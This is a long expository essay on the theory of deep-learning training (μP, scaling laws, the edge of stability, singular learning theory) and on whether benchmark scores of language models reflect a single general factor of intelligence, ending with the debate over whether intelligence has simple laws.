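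The method in *Tensor Programs V* is useful only if the small model is wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but narrow enough that its loss still improves with width. Otherwise the large model would be unnecessary. The experiments show that such widths exist, but the theory didn't explain why. Later work suggests the reason is that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

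### What later tests of μP found

μP assumes that changes to the weights line up with the inputs far better than the weights themselves do, by a margin that grows with width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, checked this on language models with up to a billion parameters. The assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that the margin disappeared at every width, so wide and narrow networks needed changes of the same relative size. μP made the changes in the wide ones too small.

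Learning rates still carried over from small models to large ones because of weight decay, a routine method that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Late in training, the size of each change relative to the weights depends on the learning rate multiplied by the decay rate. Dividing the learning rate by 16 and multiplying the decay rate by 16 leaves the product the same, which cancels the effect of μP except for a gentler start to training. Kosson and colleagues got much of the same benefit without μP by raising the learning rate exponentially, although this needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

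They attribute the failure partly to the infinite limit, which assumes that the width is much larger than the number of examples in each step. In their experiments, each step used about a million pieces of text, while no layer had more than about 6,000 inputs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), citing earlier research, likewise reports that the method works mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay. μP is therefore a useful method that came from theory, but the theory explains only the beginning of training.

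Companies do seem to use μP. Jamie Simon said in an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, that μP was heavily used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The evidence that Kosson and colleagues list for commercial models is mostly indirect. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP, and Meta used an internal technique for Llama 4 that may be similar.

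Theory has also clarified how the learning rate should change with the number of examples in each step. If engineers double both and take half as many steps, plain gradient descent follows nearly the same path. Theorists explain this rule by treating training as smooth motion with random noise, and doubling both leaves the amount of noise unchanged. For optimisers like Adam, the same approach predicts that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the number of examples per step.

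### Scaling laws

Researchers found the best-known regularity in deep learning by experiment. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of language models falls as a power of model size, data and training compute. The fitted exponent for size was 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, a cut of about 5 per cent. The relation held across many orders of magnitude.

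Kaplan's results suggested that companies with more computing power should spend most of it on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded instead that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. One of their fits was

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of pieces of text. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that no model could avoid, which corresponds to Shannon's entropy of the text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. The formula gives it a loss of

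$$1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

Doubling Chinchilla's parameters would lower its predicted loss by about 0.018, and doubling its training data would lower it by about 0.029. Chinchilla outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters and was trained on less text with about the same computing power.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, recovered most of the data from one of Hoffmann's graphs and fitted the formula again. They got a constant of 1.817, numerators of 482 and 2,085, and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. They also found the original margins of error far too narrow for the number of models involved. For Chinchilla, the new fit gives a loss of 1.97, close to the original figure, but this is only 0.16 above the lowest possible loss, compared with 0.25 in the original fit. Formulas that give similar losses for existing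 models can therefore give different estimates of how much improvement is left.

### Why the exponents are hard to predict

A theory of scaling should explain why loss follows a power law and predict the exponent before anyone trains the models. One kind of explanation derives the power law in the loss from a power law in the data. Suppose predicting text takes a great many separate skills, and the $k$-th most common one is needed with frequency proportional to $1/k^{1+\alpha}$. If a network of size $n$ learns the $n$ most common skills, the loss from the remaining ones is roughly proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$.

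This argument replaces one unexplained exponent with another unless someone can measure the frequency of skills separately. Other proposals derive the exponent from the number of dimensions in the data, or from the way networks pack many features into few units. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. They cite 2026 work by Cagnetta and colleagues as a step towards this. But they also cite two other papers from that year as reasons to think the exponents may depend on the network's design and the optimiser, in which case even a perfect description of the data would not be enough to predict them.

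### The edge of stability

A second empirical law concerns the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its slope changes. In the earlier example of a network with one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $(2\theta - 6)^2$, the curvature is 8. The loss is lowest at $\theta = 3$, and each step of gradient descent multiplies the parameter's distance from that value by $1 - 8\eta$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.05, the distance shrinks to 0.6 times its previous size at each step. With a rate of 0.25, the factor is −1, so a parameter that starts at 1 jumps to 5, then back to 1, and keeps alternating. At any higher rate, the jumps grow. In general, gradient descent is stable on such a bowl-shaped loss only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$.

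In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks usually reach this limit and keep learning, rather than staying below it or failing. They trained three kinds of network to recognise images, using all the examples in every step, and recorded the curvature in the steepest direction. The curvature rose to $2/\eta$, then hovered there while the loss kept falling. At a learning rate of 0.02, for example, it settled near 100. They called this regime the edge of stability.

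A network with two weights shows how instability can correct itself. Suppose its output is $w_1 w_2$, the right answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The weights 4 and 0.25 give the right answer, and so do 1 and 1. The curvature is about 16 at the first pair and 2 at the second. With a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 10, which rules out the first pair. If it starts at 4 and 0.3, the error grows from 0.2 to 5.7 over five steps. On the sixth step the error drops to 0.23, and the weights then settle where the curvature is about 2.3.

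Under very small steps, the difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ never changes, as Saxe and colleagues showed for linear networks. With larger steps, each step multiplies this difference by $1 - \eta^2 r^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is the error. Large oscillations therefore bring the weights closer in magnitude, which lowers the curvature, unless the error gets so large that training breaks down.

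In real networks the correction is usually gentler. Alex Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that oscillations in a steep direction push the weights towards flatter regions, which offsets the curvature's tendency to rise. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the path of the weights, averaged over the oscillations, follows smooth gradient descent with an added penalty for curvature. Their equations closely predicted the paths of realistic networks. This is probably the best example of how a theory of training could develop, from a measured regularity to a mechanism and then to numerical predictions. But it mostly covers training that uses every example in every step, and language models train on small random batches. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why curvature rises in ordinary networks.

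### Singular learning theory

The two-weight network also violates an assumption of classical statistics, that different parameter values give different predictions. In a neural network, infinitely many parameter values can give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such cases. It measures how quickly the region of parameter values with nearly the lowest possible loss shrinks as the allowed loss is reduced.

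If the loss is $(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2$, both weights have to be close to 1. Requiring a loss 100 times lower makes the region of acceptable settings 100 times smaller. If the loss is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$, the acceptable settings form a strip along a curve, and the same requirement makes the strip only about 10 times narrower, as if the network had one parameter instead of two. Some researchers use this effective number of parameters to look for stages in training when a network moves from a simpler solution to a more complicated one.

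Watanabe's theorems describe an ideal learner that considers all settings at once and weighs each by how well it fits the data. Gradient descent follows a single path through those settings, so results about the ideal learner need separate testing before anyone applies them to real training runs. Simon and colleagues think this research has the same goal as theirs but uses different tools.

### Do different networks learn the same thing?

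Some evidence suggests that neural networks are more alike than their designs imply, which would make a theory of one more likely to apply to others. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Networks that sort images into classes also tend to finish training with the same geometry. The final layer places all images of a class close together and spaces the classes evenly, so that three classes form an equilateral triangle. Theorists have since shown that this arrangement minimises a commonly used loss function combined with slight weight decay.

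A bolder claim is that large models are converging on one way of representing the world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its internal representations were to those of the vision models, even though one kind had learned from text and the other from images. One possible explanation is that text and images reflect the same world.

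How similar two models appear depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose two models each place cats next to dogs, cars next to lorries, and oaks next to roses. A measure that compares only nearest neighbours will show perfect agreement. But if one model places the animals close to the plants and the other places them close to the vehicles, a measure that compares all the distances will show much less agreement. A 2026 analysis by Gröger and colleagues found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the choice of measure. Simon and colleagues cite this analysis and accept that nobody yet knows how far the convergence extends.

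### Objections to learning mechanics

Competent researchers have worked on theories of neural networks for decades without finding a general one, and critics take this as a sign that none exists. Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences usually took several decades to develop, and that highly capable networks are recent. Theorists can now try to explain regularities that appeared only once models became large, and they can test ideas quickly with experiments.

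A more specific complaint is that theorists can solve only systems much simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that extending the theory to language models will take a long time, but they argue that partial theories are useful in the meantime, and give scaling laws, μP and some newer optimisers as examples. Scaling laws are weak support, since they came from measurement and still lack an accepted explanation. μP is better support, but engineers could have found similar rules by experimenting on small models or by analysing simple linear networks. Much of the remaining theory explains things that practitioners had already noticed. So there is stronger evidence that parts of training obey exact mathematics than that this mathematics will guide the development of the most advanced models.

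Other critics think that theorists are studying the wrong object and that the field needs a theory of data. In a well-known 2016 experiment that supports this view, researchers trained standard image networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled a lorry. The networks memorised the labels almost perfectly, though they could learn nothing that applied to new pictures. The same designs trained in the same way do well on new pictures when the labels are correct. A theory that describes only the network and its training therefore can't explain why networks succeed on natural data.

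Simon and colleagues answer that both theories are necessary. The experiment with the output multiplier suggests that they are right, because the data were the same in both runs and a single setting determined whether the network learned the structure of the task. The main gap is in the theory of data. Theorists usually assume random inputs from a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of natural language. A few regularities are known, such as Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

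Some critics also say that following weights and gradients is too detailed a way to understand how a model behaves. Simon and colleagues compare their work to physics, mechanistic interpretability (which tries to identify the algorithms inside trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary. The comparison is reasonable, but it also narrows the claim in their title, because physics underlies biology and psychology, yet nobody can use physics alone to work out whether a child will understand long division.

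### From loss to ability

A theory of training could be complete without any reference to intelligence. For example, the arithmetic behind μP would be the same if the training text were a list of telephone numbers.

Loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities, because it is an average. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that can be predicted only by doing arithmetic. A model that guesses uniformly among the ten digits has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, on each one. If it learned to do the arithmetic perfectly, its average loss would fall by only 0.00023. The two published fits for Chinchilla differ by more than 100 times that amount. A scaling law could therefore be accurate enough for engineering and still not predict when a model will learn arithmetic.

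Learning mechanics would have to connect its quantities to something like Chollet's efficiency at acquiring skills before it could become part of a theory of intelligence. The closest results so far compare lazy networks with feature-learning ones. Theorists have proved that when the answer depends on only a few directions in the data, networks that learn features can succeed with fewer examples than any method with a fixed measure of similarity. This result is an exact statement about learning efficiency, but the proofs assume normally distributed inputs and tasks far simpler than anything a language model does.

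## Whether tests of ability measure a single quantity

Tests measure particular abilities more directly than loss does, but there are endlessly many possible tests, and a theory of intelligence needs a quantity to describe. If scores on very different tests mostly reflected one underlying quantity, it would be the obvious candidate. Psychologists have looked for such a quantity in people for over a century, and AI researchers have recently applied the same methods to language models.

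### The general factor in people

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. A correlation measures the strength of this link, and is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they show no such tendency. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at 0.45 to 0.50. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that the correlations were all positive and proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or *g*, explained them.

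Factor analysis is a way of looking for such a variable. Suppose many people take four tests, and their scores have these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If one factor is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory reproduce the whole table. For example, vocabulary and arithmetic give 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. One can work out the loadings without ever observing the factor. For vocabulary, the calculation is

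$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42}} = 0.8.$$

The square of a loading is the share of the variance in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. Here the four squares average 43.5 per cent, which is typical of human tests. Four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so the fit could have failed. Real tables never fit perfectly, so researchers look for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations and add more factors if the errors are too large.

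*g* works well as a statistical summary. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites findings that the general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that *g* predicts education, job performance and health. He distinguishes this regularity from the claim that *g* is a single mental capacity that causes people to do well. Spearman made that causal claim and thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy.

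### Two explanations without a single cause

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can arise without any general capacity. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated components, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If the vocabulary test uses 640 and the arithmetic test 490, they will have about 314 in common. If a score is simply the sum of the components used, the correlation between the two tests is

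$$\frac{314}{\sqrt{640 \times 490}} \approx 0.56.$$

If puzzles use 360 components and memory uses 250, the rest of the table also stays the same. A high loading now means only that a test uses many components.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, in which abilities help each other to develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and learns more words by reading. Suppose two abilities would reach the unrelated levels $K_1$ and $K_2$ on their own, but each also gains a quarter of the other's final level. The final levels are then

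$$x_1 = K_1 + 0.25\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + 0.25\,x_1.$$

Each final level depends on both $K_1$ and $K_2$, so the final levels are correlated even though the abilities had nothing in common at the start. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ vary equally from child to child, the correlation is $2 \times 0.25/(1 + 0.25^2)$, or 0.47, which is about the human average.

A table of correlations can't show which of these explanations is right. If Thomson was right, *g* could still be a useful quantity, since temperature also summarises a vast number of separate parts. A more serious difficulty is that *g* is calculated from differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no correlations and no *g*, though nobody would be less intelligent. By contrast, a litre of water has a temperature whether or not other litres differ from it.

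### The general factor in language models

The same analysis can be applied to models and benchmarks instead of people and tests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. Their twelve tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading and various kinds of knowledge. The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a later copy of the same company's leaderboard and counted each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate model. Krakauer's study was much smaller.

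| Study | Models or settings | Tests | Variance that the largest factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies extracted their factors in different ways, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But all the percentages are higher than the 40 to 50 per cent usual in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because the benchmarks are long, with a median of 300 questions, so luck has less effect on the scores. Among the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was only 0.63. Their tests were also more alike than a set of tests for people would be. None involved spatial ability, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same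 test.

They call the result "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired through training. The distinction is crucial under Chollet's definition, but correlations between scores can't show which of the two it is.

### Size, date and shared training

Large models tend to do better than small ones on everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters. Kearns (2026) suspects, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the largest component in such studies may mainly reflect model size. According to Zhu's summary of Kearns's results, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a scaling law predicts.

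Companies rarely publish parameter counts for their best models, so studies of recent systems use the release date instead. Newer models have usually had more computing power, better data and better training methods. In Krakauer's data, the release date accounts for 47 per cent of the variance on a test of school mathematics and 72 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. The two tests would therefore have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72}$, or 0.58, even if they had nothing else in common.

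Krakauer removed the trend by comparing each model with the score expected for its date. The largest component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and every correlation stayed positive. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The estimate of that change is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

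So a general factor probably remains among models released at about the same time, but that doesn't show that it is a single capacity. Companies train on overlapping collections of text, and one that spends more than its rivals is likely to improve its model's mathematics and general knowledge together. All these studies compare finished models. Researchers could go further by experimenting, for instance by giving one of two otherwise identical models extra training in mathematics and checking whether its reading also improves. They can do this far more freely with neural networks than with children.

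### How many factors there are

Other researchers have found more than one factor. Zhu reports that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in the scores of 29 models, and Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Under a common rule, researchers keep a factor only if it accounts for more variance than they would expect from random numbers. Zhu's data contain a single factor by that rule, but with only 96 rows, a second factor would have to be large to pass.

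Zhu therefore added a test based on prediction. He hid the scores on one of four benchmarks of professional or practical work and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse, the average predicted better than the three factors. A single number therefore seems to capture most of the real differences between these models and miss a small part.

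Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. With four benchmarks, the largest component's share was 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 per cent for models from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. He also found that most correlations became negative once he removed the general component, with an average of −0.24. But when five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it forces what is left of their scores to add up to about zero, so the correlations have to average about −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

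### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis needs models that have all taken the same tests, but benchmarks go out of date quickly. Early models score close to zero on the hardest current benchmarks, and the best current models get nearly everything right on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who took different tests.

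It assumes that the expected score depends only on the gap between the model's capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$, and on a slope $\alpha$ for each benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that level. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on the first and from 25 to 72 per cent on the second.

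Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50 per cent on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. An intermediate model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one, so its capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points harder. A new model scores 73 per cent on the hard benchmark, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 40 points above the old model, even though the two models were never scored on the same benchmark.

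A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula doesn't determine where zero is or how large a point is, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### What the steady trend shows

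Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then the highest ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reached 167. The trend is good evidence that each generation of models succeeds on benchmarks that earlier ones failed, and has done so at a steady pace.

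It is much weaker evidence that intelligence grows by equal amounts each year, because the formula determines what counts as an equal amount. For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model gains ten points by going from 50 to 73 per cent and another ten by going from 73 to 88. A different S-shaped curve would keep the models in much the same order but space them differently.

Ho and colleagues supply a striking example of how much the scale matters. They compared their estimates with "time horizons" from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. On the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 has a capability of about 2.65, the relation was

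$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

The best models' capability was rising by 0.55 a year, which multiplies the time horizon by $e^{3.69 \times 0.55}$, or about 7.6, each year. Progress was therefore linear on one scale and exponential on the other. No known law gives a reason to prefer one of these scales, in the way that the laws of heat can give a reason to prefer one thermometer over another.

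The faster rise since 2024 may also be partly due to the choice of tests. If designers added many benchmarks of multi-step reasoning just as companies began to train models for it, the index would have given more weight to what the new models do best. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks. It tries to limit the effect by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

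### Uneven abilities

Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that one number can capture a model's capabilities, though they write that this "is of course not the case". Their prediction errors show where the assumption fails. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that combined images with text. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the benchmark with images and text, and at least one did worse on the programming benchmark. This suggests that the companies had trained their models for different things.

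In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks, worse at others, and liable to make bizarre mistakes even where it excels. For example, some image-recognition programs misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In reply to critics who take such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing, Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody regards as proof that people lack intelligence.

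Their main argument is that any single scale needs a list of tasks and a weight for each. One reasonable list might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable list might give it a very different score. They think any choice between the lists would be arbitrary. Universal intelligence has the same problem, except that the choice of reference machine determines the weights.

The weights matter less when the tests are more strongly correlated. Suppose one person averages five tests and another averages five different ones. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.8, about the average in Zhu's data, the two averages correlate at 0.95, so the choice of tests hardly affects the ranking. If every pair correlates at only 0.1, the two averages correlate at 0.36. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses most when correlations are weak. So their argument is weak against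 a ranking of current language models, but strong against a scale meant to include language models, chess programs, people and bats.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to compare AI with people directly. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, tested each one separately and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

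Studies of the general factor in models can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If every model gets zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. Models can therefore show a strong general factor and still have abilities that are very uneven by human standards.

The total also depends on how one combines the scores. Adding them lets a high score in mathematics make up for a zero in long-term memory. Multiplying them would give GPT-5 a total of zero because of its zero in long-term memory. Multiplying might be better for a job that requires every ability, and adding for a job that can be divided among several workers, but neither is simply the correct measure of intelligence.

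### Where the system begins and ends

A test score measures a whole system, and a language model is only part of that system. Other software, called a harness, gives the model the questions, carries out its actions and controls which earlier events it can still see. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to Chollet's puzzles, puts a system in small interactive environments, all of which people can solve, without explaining the rules or the goal.

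In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point gap is larger than the improvement in the best score between March and July 2026, from 0.5 to about 30 per cent.

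The foundation sensibly uses the standard harness to compare models, because otherwise a company could gain an advantage through software that has nothing to do with the model. But a customer who wants the task done cares about the higher score, and neither figure is wrong. A steam engine's efficiency likewise depends on whether one counts the losses in its boiler, beam and pump. Engineers could measure those losses, but nobody can yet calculate how much a given harness will add to a given model's score.

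Measures of AI ability differ in how they treat a model tested at several settings. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, the ECI takes each model's best score on a benchmark across all the settings that testers tried, whereas Zhu treats each setting as a separate case. When he counted each underlying model only once, the first factor accounted for 90.2 per cent of the shared variance, up from 74.5 per cent. The evidence for a single quantity therefore depends partly on whether each setting counts as a separate system.

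### Whether the field has a thermometer

People came to trust thermometers when independent instruments began to agree. Measures of AI ability also agree fairly well on how models rank. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from tests of AI agents, ranks 74 models in roughly the same order as the ECI. Two of the main results in *Frontier Lag* keep the same direction when Artificial Analysis's index replaces the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks.

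This agreement is less impressive than agreement between thermometers would be. Averages of strongly correlated tests are almost bound to agree with each other, as the example with ten tests shows. Time horizons are a better check, because METR measures them in units of human working time. But time horizons and capability estimates have both risen steadily for years, and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated. It would be stricter to check whether the measures still agree on models released in the same month. Such models differ much less, so errors in the scores matter more.

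The field probably has something close to a thermoscope, which can rank models but not measure the gaps between them. It works for general-purpose language models that are far enough apart in ability. It doesn't extend to a chess program, which can't take most of the tests. It would also misjudge people, because nobody knows as much law, medicine and programming as a language model, but most people have a lasting memory of recent events that the models lack. Anyone can check a thermometer by freezing and boiling water, but the fixed points of the ECI, 130 and 150, are set by two commercial products that their makers can withdraw.

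## Researchers' arguments for and against a theory

Benchmark rankings of language models don't show whether intelligence will ever have exact laws. Researchers have argued about that question using evidence from animal brains, the history of technology and general views about which subjects turn out to be simple. Some of the arguments are older than today's language models, so we can compare them with what has happened since.

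### General principles or a collection of tricks

The AI pioneer John McCarthy once estimated that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. He expected a few deep ideas to come first and the large engineering project to follow. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who study the evolution of the mind, compared human intelligence to a Swiss army knife, with many tools that each evolved for a particular problem. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) treats these views as two ends of a scale. It calls intelligence "intelligible" to the extent that efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, like those of physics.

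The mathematics that researchers review gives some support to each side. With unlimited computing power, an algorithm that fits in 100 lines of Python can eventually predict any source of data as well as any other computable method. This doesn't show that an equally general algorithm could run on a real computer. A theorem Manuel Blum proved in 1967 limits how far any procedure can speed up other computations. It suggests that for some physical processes there may be no faster way to predict the outcome than to let them run, so no finite intelligence could predict everything.

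Salamon and colleagues find some encouragement in ordinary computers. Turing showed that a universal machine can run any program, but not that an affordable one could run useful programs quickly. Engineers found that fairly simple general-purpose hardware could do this for a great many tasks. This is a precedent for turning a mathematical possibility into a practical device, though most of the difficulty of AI may lie in the program rather than the hardware.

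Researchers also cite evolution as evidence for both views. If intelligence follows from general principles, evolution might produce a cleverer animal by adding more copies of existing brain structures. If it is a collection of tricks, each has to evolve separately, because no simple change to the existing tricks would produce a new one. The evidence for general principles is that brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species, and that complex learning evolved separately in the octopus family, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The evidence for a collection of tricks is that people are very good at seeing and navigating but bad at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general-purpose thinking.

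Some researchers looked to human culture and AI research for evidence of whether intelligence is intelligible, meaning that it follows from general principles, and found mixed evidence. The scientific method, a general idea, made communities more capable, but so did specific ideas such as potato farming and plastics. In AI, they contrasted Bayesian networks, a general way to reason with probabilities, with Google's method for ranking web pages, which is specific to one task. They concluded that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility, but called this conclusion extremely preliminary.

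Intelligence correlates with brain size, but this fits both the view that intelligence has a simple, general basis and the view that it is a collection of special-purpose tricks. A larger brain could also have room for more tricks. Complex learning evolved separately more than once, which suggests that evolution can reach it fairly easily, but something that evolves easily can still have no short description.

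Salamon and colleagues also argued that if intelligence is intelligible, human-level AI should arrive through a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and people may be able to understand it well enough to show that it is safe. If it isn't, they expected gradual progress and systems too complicated to prove safe. Events since 2010 have partly matched both predictions. The method for training language models is simple and general, and enlarging the networks has improved them at a wide range of tasks. But measured ability has risen fairly steadily, and nobody fully understands the trained networks. The scale assumes that a simple method produces an understandable result, which hasn't been true of neural networks so far. A theory of how networks learn could therefore succeed even if what they learn remains a collection of special cases.

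### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo put the case against rationality realism in 2018. Physicists can define momentum with precise equations and prove things about it, but biologists have no such equation for fitness, and Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness. His argument, which he offered more to explain his position than to prove it, was roughly this:

1. Intelligence in people, animals and neural networks is messy, and most human reasoning consists of loose associations that nobody knows how to formalise.
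2. Most things have no simple exact theory, so people who expect one for intelligence need a special reason.
3. Without such a reason, we should doubt that intelligence has one.

Ngo did not see AIXI, a formal model of an ideal agent, as a reason to accept realism. He pointed out that physics also covers living things, but nobody would call it a simple description of biology. He did accept one fact in favour of realism, that human minds cope with many problems they did not evolve to solve. But he argued that animals can also thrive in unfamiliar habitats, and this doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

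Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI safety, replied that a simple theory can cover messy examples. We expect fairly simple physics to tell us which shapes a continent can have, even though we don't expect a short formula for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets. A human brain is likewise one arbitrary mind, and a theory of intelligence would describe the whole range of possible minds. Kosoy added that such a theory should be simple because people use reasoning to decide which physical theory is correct, which makes reasoning even more fundamental than physics.

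The coastline example answers Ngo's first premise well, but the claim about what is fundamental is less convincing. Ngo replied that mathematicians can analyse noughts and crosses completely, even though mathematics is far more complicated than the game. Similarly, reasoning could lead people to simple laws of physics without being simple itself.

The two also disagreed about what a theory is for. Kosoy pointed out that fitness has a clear enough definition, the expected number of descendants. Ngo said that one could define intelligence just as easily, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, but that this only specifies what to measure. He wanted a model of how intelligence works. He said that mathematical models of evolution are true, but that nobody can use them to build a better bird. He expected an abstract theory of intelligence to yield conclusions such as "agents with more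 computing power do better in new environments", which would be of little use in making AI safe.

Kosoy thought that birds were a misleading example, because improving a bird means modifying an existing, badly designed system. People who build something from scratch, such as a car, rely on mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics. Trial and error is a poor way to prevent rare explosions, because a fault may occur too rarely to show up in affordable tests.

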